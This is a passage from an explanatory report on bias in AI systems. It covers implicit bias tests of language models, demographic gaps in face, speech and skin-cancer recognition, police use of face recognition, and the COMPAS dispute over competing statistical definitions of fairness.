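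The claim that bias can survive preference training has good support. Hofmann and colleagues found this with dialect, and the 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues found it with word choices. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also suggest that training on human preferences may itself spread bias, but the two experiments don't show this, since hidden bias stayed about the same in both. They also overstate the evidence when they report bias in every important social category that researchers have tested. Bai and colleagues found none in associations with Asian and Hispanic names.

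The evidence that models amplify bias is much weaker. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say that studies typically find larger effects in a model's output than in its training data or in people, and cite five papers. Two are about cognitive dissonance and moral decisions rather than social groups, a third is about judging character from faces, and a fourth is about image generators. Seshadri and colleagues traced most of one apparent amplification in image generators to the wording of captions.

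The fifth is the dialect study, which never measured how strongly the training text associates the dialect with negative traits. Hofmann and colleagues found that the models' stereotypes were more negative than any recorded in surveys about African Americans since 1933. But survey respondents answered direct questions about a racial group, while the models responded to unlabeled text. People might also give harsher answers to an indirect test. Marin-Llobet and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they describe the stereotypes as worse than "anything contemporary humans willingly say". A fair comparison would give people and models the same tweets and questions.

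The commentary again cites the studies of dialect and word associations, along with two others, as evidence that models are getting worse. Hofmann and colleagues found more hidden prejudice in larger models, as did Bai and colleagues. But a larger model isn't necessarily a newer one, and Bai and colleagues found no link between a model's size and the bias in its decisions.

Zhao and colleagues' 2025 study provides better evidence. Their test gave a model five names or words for each of two groups and had it choose two to complete a sentence about a pair of opposite traits. The score is the share of sentences in which both choices fit the stereotype. Averaged over six topics, the score was 0.60 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.75 for the newer GPT-4o. It was 0.50 for Llama-2-70B and 0.68 for the newer and larger Llama-3.1-405B.

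These increases do not necessarily mean that the models became more prejudiced. A model that ignored the meaning and picked two of the ten words at random would match the stereotype

5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 28% of the time.

A weak model may score low because it doesn't follow the task or recognize the stereotype, and its score may rise as it becomes more capable. Bai and colleagues similarly say that a model with no implicit bias may be unable to detect stereotypes. On race, the six models in Zhao and colleagues' study scored between 0.27 and 0.46, so some were close to random. The highest scores were for matching men and women with occupations in which they are the majority, which partly depends on knowing employment figures.

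Newer models have done worse on some indirect tests, but the evidence does not show that language models as a whole are becoming more biased. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, only the oldest model was biased in favor of white candidates and men, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable gap. Reasoning cut word-association bias by about two-thirds in two of the four model families that Apsel and Jones tested.

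Marin-Llobet and colleagues make a stronger case that cleaner training data would not be enough. They cite evidence that language models prefer text written by other language models and can develop biases toward invented groups when choosing among equally good candidates. Existing prejudice in the training data cannot easily explain either result.

### From experiments to real decisions

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how well indirect tests predict behavior, in people as well as in models. The tests can also force a judgment that a sensible person would refuse to make. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, ChatGPT-4o had to say whether John, a white patient, or Marcus, a Black patient, was better at following medical advice. It chose John, although the prompt did not describe how either man had behaved. About 66% of valid decisions in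 the study followed a discriminatory pattern, compared with 50% expected by chance. This result is a reason not to ask a model such questions, but it doesn't measure how often the model would misjudge patients whose records contain relevant facts.

Résumé experiments are closer to real use, because companies already use software to screen applicants, but they still simplify the screening process. Gao and colleagues had models judge each candidate separately, so they may have missed a bias that appears only when a model ranks candidates against each other. Real applicants also have different qualifications, which may outweigh a name in most cases, so that bias mainly affects borderline applicants.

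The company that sells a screening tool chooses the model, writes the prompt and sets the cutoff, and a recruiter may overrule the result. Experiments by outsiders usually reproduce none of these conditions. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Evidence about how those tools treated actual applicants would be more useful than another chatbot experiment with invented applicants.

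None of these experiments included the strongest models available in late 2026, and the résumé tests mostly used small or inexpensive ones. The results vary too much to give current models a single bias score. An employer who wants to know whether a model is biased should test it with the prompt, kind of applicants and type of decision it will be used for, and retest it whenever one of these changes.

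## Why can a system pass its tests and still fail some groups?

People usually infer more from a good test score than it supports. The score is an average, so it can hide errors in a group with few test cases. The test labels may contain the same mistakes as the training labels. The test also covers particular people, places and equipment, and buyers may use the system with different ones.

### Small groups disappear into the average

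Suppose a company tests a face-matching system on 1,000 people, 20 of whom belong to one minority. The system makes errors on 1% of the majority and 10% of the minority, so its overall error rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18%.

Overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a small group. If a company tests a system on 1,000 people, 20 of whom belong to a minority, and the system makes errors on 1% of the majority and 10% of the minority, the company can truthfully advertise 98.8% accuracy. Even if the system failed on all 20 members of the minority, its accuracy would still be 97%.

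Reporting the minority's results separately would reveal a possible problem, but not its size. Two errors among 20 people is an error rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%, so the true gap could be close to zero or three times as large as it looks. To estimate a 10% error rate to within 2 percentage points, the company would have to test about 860 people from that group.

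### Gender Shades

Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are shared collections of test data. For years, the main benchmarks for faces consisted mostly of photos of white men. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photos, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One 2014 system scored 97.35% on it, but its developers did not break the figure down by race or gender.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two newer benchmarks, IJB-A and Adience, and built a third. They classified faces with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". Their benchmark consists of official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which all have many women in parliament.

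| Benchmark | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A (2015) | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience (2014) | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Parliaments (2017) | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

In 2017 they used the portraits to test three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The table shows the share of each group that the programs got wrong.

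| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker women made up 21% of the faces but 61% to 72% of the errors. An older benchmark would have hidden much of this. If IBM's program had made errors at the same rates on the mix of people in IJB-A, its overall error rate would have been

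0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% ≈ 5.1%,

less than half of what it was on the parliamentarians.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, with steadier poses, which might have explained the gap in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the 437 South Africans separately, because their photos were consistent and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker South African women and none of the other South Africans. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter women, so the true error rate for lighter women could be as high as about 13%, which is still clearly below 23.8%.

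Buolamwini and Gebru don't conclude that skin color itself caused the errors, because darker skin may go along with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in the programs' training data. The companies had not disclosed what data they used.

The companies' later results suggest that the problem was fixable. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the three programs on the same portraits. The error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, did much worse, with error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Public criticism seems to have led the companies it named to improve their programs. But the retest used the same 1,270 faces, so it doesn't measure how much the programs improved on other people's photos.

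### Tests that repeat the errors of the training data

If the test labels come from the same biased assessors as the training labels, a biased model can score higher than an accurate one. Suppose 50 of 100 women who apply to be laboratory technicians are suitable, but the assessors wrongly rejected 10 of those 50. A model that judges all 100 women correctly scores 90% on the test. A model that repeats the assessors' mistakes scores 100%, so the laboratory buys the biased model. Reporting women's results separately doesn't reveal the problem, because those results are scored against the same faulty labels. The same thing happens when the labels measure the wrong thing, such as health spending instead of illness.

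The way developers collect test cases can also leave out the hard ones. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that most large face benchmarks began with software that searched web pictures for faces. If that software tends to miss dark faces in poor light, few such faces get into the benchmark, and a recognition system loses few points for failing on them. The makers of IJB-A avoided such software for this reason, though four-fifths of the people in their benchmark still had lighter skin.

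Washington, Rhue and colleagues (2022), in *Uncoupling Inequality*, describe a similar gap in software that looks for signs of depression in what people write. The software relies on keywords such as "sad" and "upset", which typically come from samples of white people. In their work with Black teenagers, the words associated with depression were "sick" and "tired". A developer who gathers test posts by searching for "sad" and "upset" won't see the posts the software misses. Washington and colleagues give no error rates, so their example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. They also warn that companies treat research benchmarks as targets for commercial products, which carries one dataset's gaps into many systems.

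### Skin cancer on darker skin

Even a sound test can provide little information about people or conditions it did not include. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) showed this with three models that judge from a photograph whether a skin lesion is malignant. They collected 656 pictures from Stanford clinics. Doctors had removed each lesion and examined it in a laboratory, so the labels did not depend on how it looked. The researchers matched patients with the lightest and darkest skin by age, sex and type of diagnosis.

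They measured performance by the probability that a model gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The three models had scored about 0.9 in their original tests, but scored only 0.56, 0.65 and 0.67 on the Stanford pictures.

| Model | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
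| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The overall drop partly reflects harder cases, since doctors remove lesions they are unsure about. That doesn't explain the difference between light and dark skin, because the researchers matched the patients. The estimates are imprecise, with only about 50 malignant lesions in each group, but all three models did worse on dark skin. Further training on some of the new pictures closed the gap.

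Dermatologists who looked at the same pictures also did worse on dark skin. Dermatologists label many skin datasets by looking at photos, so a test on such a dataset could have missed some of the models' errors.

### Speech recognition and Black speakers

Developers of speech recognition measure its errors by comparing the software's transcript with a careful human one:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken.

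If someone says "she been had that job" and the software writes "she had that job", it has dropped one of five words, an error rate of 20%.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 19.8 hours of audio and matched the Black and white speakers by age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five systems had a large gap. Microsoft's had the fewest errors, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the most, at 45% and 23%.

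The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so region may explain some of the difference. Vocabulary and grammar probably explain little of it, because the gap was proportionally just as large when the researchers compared identical phrases spoken by both groups. This suggests that the systems had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm. Errors also increased with the number of African American English features in a person's speech, so an average for all Black speakers understates the problem for some and overstates it for others.

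The companies have since replaced these systems, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. They do show how differently software that millions of people were already using can perform for two groups.

### Searching for a face among thousands

*Gender Shades* tested programs that predict a person's gender. Face recognition is a different task, in which software compares two photos and calculates a score for how similar the faces are. If the score is above a threshold, the software reports a match. A false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photos of two different people.

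The US standards agency NIST has tested face recognition algorithms for years. In 2019, it reported that most of them performed differently for different demographic groups. Accuracy has improved greatly since then. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) says that a leading algorithm will find a person in a database every time if the photos are good, genuine and not too old. Demographics is one of the caveats. This claim also applies only to people who are in the database, while false positives are mostly a risk to people who are not in it.

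A small difference in false positives becomes a large one when software searches a whole database, known as a gallery, because every photo in it is another chance for a false match. For a person from group *i* who is not in the gallery,

chance of a false match ≈ Σ (number of people from group *j* in the gallery × false match rate between *i* and *j*), summed over all groups *j*.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the gallery. Suppose two different women match 1 time in 100,000, two different men match 1 time in 10 million, and women never match men. The chance of a false match is then

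- for a woman: 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20%
- for a man: 80,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.8%

The exact share of searches for a woman that produce at least one false match is 18%, because a single search can produce several. The share is this high even though both of the original error rates look negligible and women are a minority in the gallery.

The differences in NIST's own test are even larger for some algorithms. The test covers men and women from four regions of birth and uses a gallery of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women produced a false match. For one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. The gallery contained more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which created more chances for a false match, but the rate per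 comparison was still about 60 times as high. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

NIST finds that false positives are generally more common for women, for African and Asian faces, and for the old and very young. These differences are much larger than those in false negatives. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps remained in NIST's latest tests of one-to-one matching.

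The two kinds of error have different causes. False negatives often come from poor photography, such as underexposure of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a tall person. False positives occur even in excellent photos. NIST blames developers who don't train their algorithms on diverse faces or to equalize false positives between groups. Critics have objected that NIST's pictures are too good to represent real conditions. NIST accepts that it lacks examples of every kind of bad picture, but replies that bad pictures aren't necessary to produce these false positives. It is still unclear how bad pictures affect the gaps between groups.

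### Face recognition in police work

British police search the Police National Database, which holds more than 16 million facial images, for people who resemble a suspect. NPL (2025), the UK's national measurement laboratory, tested the software police use for these searches. When the right person was among the images searched, the software found that person more than 99% of the time at the setting police use, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

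False positives were a different matter. *Urgent clarity sought over racial bias in UK police facial recognition technology* quotes the laboratory's rates at a lower threshold:

| Group | Searches with a false positive |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The rate for all Black people is about 14 times the rate for Black men and just over half the rate for Black women, so it describes neither group well.

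A higher threshold reduces false positives for everyone, but it also gives detectives fewer leads. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use one they knew was biased. The software was also out of date. Its maker told Biometric Update that later versions were more accurate and much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office, the responsible ministry, has bought a replacement from another company and says the new software has no statistically significant bias.

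The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. About a week later, its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing. In its *Summary* of the test, the Home Office says police are confident that their training and procedures protect the public from the bias, but it has asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

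Those procedures include a human check of every match. This helps, but people are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces. According to Grother, algorithms are far better at it, especially when the human is tired, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group. Detectives often use no threshold and have the software list a fixed number of the most similar faces. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, and only the detective's judgment and the other evidence protect them.

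That protection has failed several times in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (October 2026) describes wrongful arrests in which police treated search results as grounds for arrest when they should have investigated them as leads. These cases show how a false match can lead to an arrest, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many searches police run or how many mistakes go unnoticed.

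Live face recognition scans everyone who passes a camera and compares their faces with a watchlist. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used it, according to a parliamentary briefing from POST. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had paused its live use after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. London's Metropolitan Police reported just one false alert in a Croydon pilot that scanned almost half a million people. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released its full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the figure. If the figure is right, few passers-by faced a wrongful stop, but one error is too few to compare error rates between groups.

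Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. Regulators found more false matches in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

### Testing each group separately

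Reporting results separately for each group would have exposed most of these gaps earlier. False positives and false negatives also need separate figures because they affect different people. In a police search, a false positive may harm an innocent person, while a false negative may help a guilty one.

The groups should include combinations, such as Black women, because separate figures for race and sex can miss a problem that affects only people in both categories. Researchers call this intersectional evaluation. In the British test, it showed that women accounted for most of the false positives among Black people.

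The number of combinations grows quickly, however. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and five age bands make 50 groups, so a perfectly balanced test of 1,000 people has only 20 in each. If the true error rate is 5% for every group, about four of the 50 will still have three or more errors by chance, an apparent rate of at least 15%. A tester who searches for the worst group will therefore find one even when the true error rates are equal. It is safer to choose the important groups in advance and treat any others that look bad as candidates for a second, larger test.

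A tester can also collect extra cases from small groups, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they chose countries with many women in parliament. This makes the result for each group more reliable, but the overall average no longer describes the population unless the tester reweights it.

Often nobody has recorded which group the test subjects belong to. NIST has no detailed data on ethnicity, so it uses country of birth as a proxy and picks countries with little recent immigration from other continents. This works well enough for comparing people born in Poland and Nigeria, but it doesn't directly measure error rates for Black and white people born in the United States. *Gender Shades* inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, and skin type from photos. Such labels can be wrong and may not match how people describe themselves.

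### Testing in the place where people will use it

External validation means testing a finished model on data from people or places not used to build it, as in the skin cancer study. Testers should leave the model unchanged, because adjusting it to the new data would turn that data into training data. They should also test it at the threshold the buyer plans to use. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* describes a 2023 test of the London force's software in which a significant racial imbalance in false positives appeared only at lower thresholds. A force that relied on the result at a high threshold and then lowered the threshold would be using the software at a setting that result did not cover.

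Passing one external test does not guarantee that a system will succeed elsewhere. NIST warns that its false positive rates for searches apply only to its own gallery, because they depend on who is in it. A police database with a different mix of people would produce different rates, even with the same algorithm and threshold. The number of false matches also depends on who is searched for. In NIST's example, searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery produce about 200 false matches for the women and 8 for the men. If police search for women twice as often, they wrongly flag twice as many women, although the algorithm is unchanged.

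NIST therefore recommends an outside test before an organization starts using a system, followed by tests of the installed system. The organization can run large batches of past photos through the installed system without acting on the results, which gives enough cases to estimate error rates for each group. It can then set the threshold to keep false positives acceptable for the group that has the most, but a stricter threshold makes the system miss more of the people it is meant to find. Changes to the software, the cameras or the people in the gallery can alter the error rates, so the organization has to repeat the tests after each change.

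## Which measure of fairness should a prediction be checked against?

Reporting results separately for each group doesn't determine which results should match. A score can be equally reliable for two groups by one measure and still produce far more false alarms for one of them. Sometimes no realistic model can make both measures equal across the groups. Researchers discovered this largely because of a dispute over one product.

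### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial questionnaire and scoring system that US courts, jails and probation offices use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it in the 1990s. COMPAS does not use race as an input. It compares each person with a reference group of offenders and gives a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

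In 2016, the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with public records to see who was arrested again within two years. They counted any medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest.

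| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share rearrested | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not rearrested, share scored medium or high | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those rearrested, share scored low | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score, and white defendants who were rearrested were more likely to have been rated low risk. Northpointe pointed to the last row. Black and white defendants with medium or high scores were rearrested at about the same rate, so the company saw no bias.

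In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp supported Northpointe's side with a more detailed check. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants were rearrested. The figures were 56% and 53% for medium scores, and 75% and 73% for high ones. The scores were therefore roughly calibrated by race. The match was looser for violent crime, where police rearrested 47% of Black and 38% of white defendants with high scores, though a statistical test found no significant racial difference after controlling for the scores.

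Flores and colleagues also objected to treating medium scores as predictions of rearrest. In their sample, which differed slightly from ProPublica's, counting only high scores lowered the false positive rate from 42% to 14% for Black defendants and from 22% to 5% for white defendants. But the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from about two to nearly three, so the choice of cutoff does not explain the disparity.

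They also object that Northpointe designed the recidivism scores for people already under supervision, such as those on probation, and not for people awaiting trial. This objection counts against Broward County as much as against ProPublica.

The data also contained a mistake. ProPublica dropped people it could not follow for two years, but kept them if they had already been rearrested. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that this raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But the mistake made the scores look more reliable than they were. With the correct rearrest rate and the same error rates, only about 52% of people with medium or high scores would have been rearrested, instead of 61%.

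### Why both sides could be right

Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that the two sides were arguing about quantities tied together by arithmetic. Four numbers describe how a yes-or-no prediction performs for a group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
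- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags.

The model correctly flags *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV people wrongly. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

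FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
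| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

This gap can arise even when no one treats the groups differently. A developer could close it by letting the false negative rates differ instead. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% while keeping the PPV the same, the model would have to miss 74% of the people in that group who have the outcome, compared with 40% in the second group.

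Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It covers scores that are probabilities, without any cutoff, and considers three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people who get a score of 0.3 have the outcome.
2. People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
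3. People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The proof is short. Call the average score *y* for people with the outcome and *x* for people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

The equation *p* = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* rearranges to *p* × (1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*) × *x*.

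If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, this equation gives both groups the same *p*. The exception is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, when the model gives a score of 1 to everyone who has the outcome and 0 to everyone else. Both sides of the equation are then zero whatever the base rate. An approximate version of the theorem shows that the three conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

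The theorem applies to any estimate of risk, including one a judge makes without a computer. It also takes the base rates as given. In Broward County these were rates of rearrest, only a proxy for offending, and nobody knows how far the true rates of offending differed.

### What calibration and error rates each leave out

Calibration matters most to the person who has to act on a score. If a 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, a judge would have to know which group a defendant belonged to in order to interpret the score. ProPublica found this kind of problem with gender. Of the people COMPAS rated high risk, 61.2% of the men but only 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years. A judge who treated all high scores alike would have been too harsh on women. Northpointe sold a version designed for women, but Broward County did not use it.

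Equalizing error rates can create the same problem deliberately. To give Black and white defendants the same false positive rate, a court might have to detain white defendants who score 5 or more but Black defendants only if they score 7 or more. Two people with a score of 6 and the same estimated risk would then be treated differently because of their race.

Equal error rates matter to people who would not have reoffended, who can lose a job or a home while in jail awaiting trial. In Broward County, people in this group were more likely to be labeled higher risk if they were Black. A calibration check cannot reveal this disparity because it groups people by their scores instead of by what they went on to do. If base rates differ because of past discrimination, calibrated scores also pass the consequences on to people who did nothing to cause them.

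Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that both measures can mislead. A lender can discriminate deliberately and still produce calibrated scores. Suppose it knows its applicants' incomes but scores them only by neighborhood. On the south side, every applicant has an 80% chance of repaying. On the north side, where most applicants are Black, half have a 90% chance and half have a 30% chance. The lender gives everyone the average for their neighborhood, which is 80 on the south side and 60 on the north side. If Black and white applicants within each neighborhood repay equally often, these scores are calibrated by race. But with a cutoff of 70, the lender refuses everyone on the north side, including the half who are more likely to repay than anyone it approves.

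Error rates have a different weakness because they depend on the mix of people in a group. Suppose a court knows everyone's exact risk, which is either 80% or 20%, and detains everyone above 50%. If half of one group and a quarter of another have the higher risk, the false positive rates are 20% and 8%, even though the court judged everyone's risk correctly and applied the same standard to both groups.

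Error rates can also improve for bad reasons. In the group above with a 40% false positive rate, the model wrongly flagged 200 of 500 people. If police now arrest another 300 people for trivial offenses, and all of them get low scores and do not reoffend, the rate falls to 200 ÷ 800 = 25%. The same 200 people are wrongly flagged, and 300 more have an arrest record.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that institutions should estimate risk as accurately as they can and then judge decisions by their consequences. This is sensible if the model predicts the outcome the institution cares about, but much less so if it predicts arrests, which depend on where police patrol.

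For a score that people read as a probability, calibration is a reasonable minimum, because without it the same score means different things for different people, and the developer can often fix that. A gap in error rates is better treated as a reason to investigate, because it may come only from different base rates, or the model may have less useful information about one group. Closing the gap is also not always the best way to help people who are wrongly flagged. In Flores and colleagues' figures, flagging only people with high scores cut the false positive rate for Black defendants by 28 percentage points, more than matching the white rate at the original cutoff would have. But it also classified more people who were later rearrested as low risk.

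### Does fairness make predictions less accurate?

A fairness rule limits which models can be chosen, so it cannot make the best possible model more accurate at predicting its target. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued in 2017 that fairness rules for pretrial decisions therefore reduce public safety somewhat. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this loss may not be real. If arrests are a biased measure of crime, a model that gets worse at predicting arrests may not get worse at predicting crime. They support this with three findings from the Broward County records.

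Their first finding is that being Black raises a person's COMPAS score by 12% to 19%. They estimated this in three ways: giving extra weight to underrepresented kinds of people, matching each Black person with a similar person of another race, and using a "causal forest", which averages many automated comparisons between similar people. All three methods assume that the people compared are alike in everything else that affects the score.

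That assumption is doubtful here. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location, but the variables they list, which include age, sex, marital status and custody status, do not include prior arrests or income. They also pooled three COMPAS scores, one of which predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date.

ProPublica's analysis controlled for prior crimes, age, sex and later rearrest, and still found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. But the general recidivism score draws on 25 items, according to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), and neither study had all of them.

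COMPAS gives two people with the same inputs the same score, whatever their race. Race can therefore affect a score only through the inputs, such as past arrests or trouble finding work. Whether such an effect is unjust depends on why those inputs differ between groups, and the three methods cannot be used to determine that.

The second finding, that models amplify the bias in COMPAS's "training dataset", mislabels the data. The records ProPublica obtained are scores that COMPAS gave to people in 2013 and 2014, so COMPAS cannot have been built from them. According to the 2012 guide, Northpointe first developed the system in 1998 and took its updated reference group from assessments made across the United States in 2004 and 2005. ProPublica also mentions a 2010 validation study of COMPAS in Broward County.

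Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a common type of model to reproduce COMPAS scores, divided into high and low. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in the records, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. This kind of amplification occurs when a model has to give a yes-or-no answer despite being uncertain. The result shows that an imitation of COMPAS can exaggerate the disparities in COMPAS, but not that COMPAS exaggerated the disparities in the arrest data its makers used, which outsiders have not seen.

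For the third finding, on accuracy, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai adjusted models in two ways and compared the predictions with actual rearrests. One adjustment, demographic parity, requires the model to label the same share of each group low risk. The other, equalized odds, requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Each adjustment was applied to a different starting model. The table combines the researchers' counts for 621 Black people and 623 others.

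| | Before demographic parity | After | Before equalized odds | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 74.2% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| People labeled high risk | 300 | 23 | 431 | 219 |
| Black people wrongly labeled high risk | 63 | 2 | 96 | 27 |
| Others wrongly labeled high risk | 27 | 1 | 45 | 12 |
| People labeled low risk but rearrested | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |

The model with demographic parity treated the groups equally by labeling 98% of people low risk. That is close to labeling everyone low risk, which would have been right 64.5% of the time without predicting anything. A court with good reasons to release nearly everyone would not need a model to do so.

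The results for equalized odds support Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's view much better, although they discuss these results less. Accuracy hardly changed, while the difference in false positive rates between Black people and others shrank from about 17 percentage points to 5. The model also became more lenient. It wrongly labeled 102 fewer people high risk, but it labeled 110 more people low risk who were later rearrested. Overall accuracy weights these two mistakes equally, but a court might not. One reason for caution is that both starting models were far more accurate than the roughly 65% that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai give as COMPAS's ceiling.

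Cofone and Khern-am-nuai show that a model that predicts arrests less accurately does not necessarily make the public less safe. They cite survey estimates that Black people were 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of those arrested for drug offenses, so a model that predicts drug arrests less well might predict drug use better. For violent crime, arrest data may err in the opposite direction, since Fogliato and colleagues found that police were less likely to make an arrest when the offender was Black. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a fairness rule could correct too much or too little. Finding out would require data on crimes that did not lead to arrest, which the Broward County records do not contain, so they have not shown that the adjusted models are as safe as the originals.

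Mortgages provide a clearer example of accuracy that may not be worth protecting. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai summarize an earlier study in which a fairness rule raised the number of Black applicants a model approved from 4,722 to 12,494, and the number of other applicants from 148,611 to 157,679. Overall accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points, and accuracy for Black applicants by almost 15. But the model had learned from lenders' past decisions, so "accuracy" meant agreement with those lenders, who may have refused creditworthy Black applicants. The data don't show who would have repaid, so the extra loans could have been profitable or caused heavy losses.

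### Equally accurate models can treat groups differently

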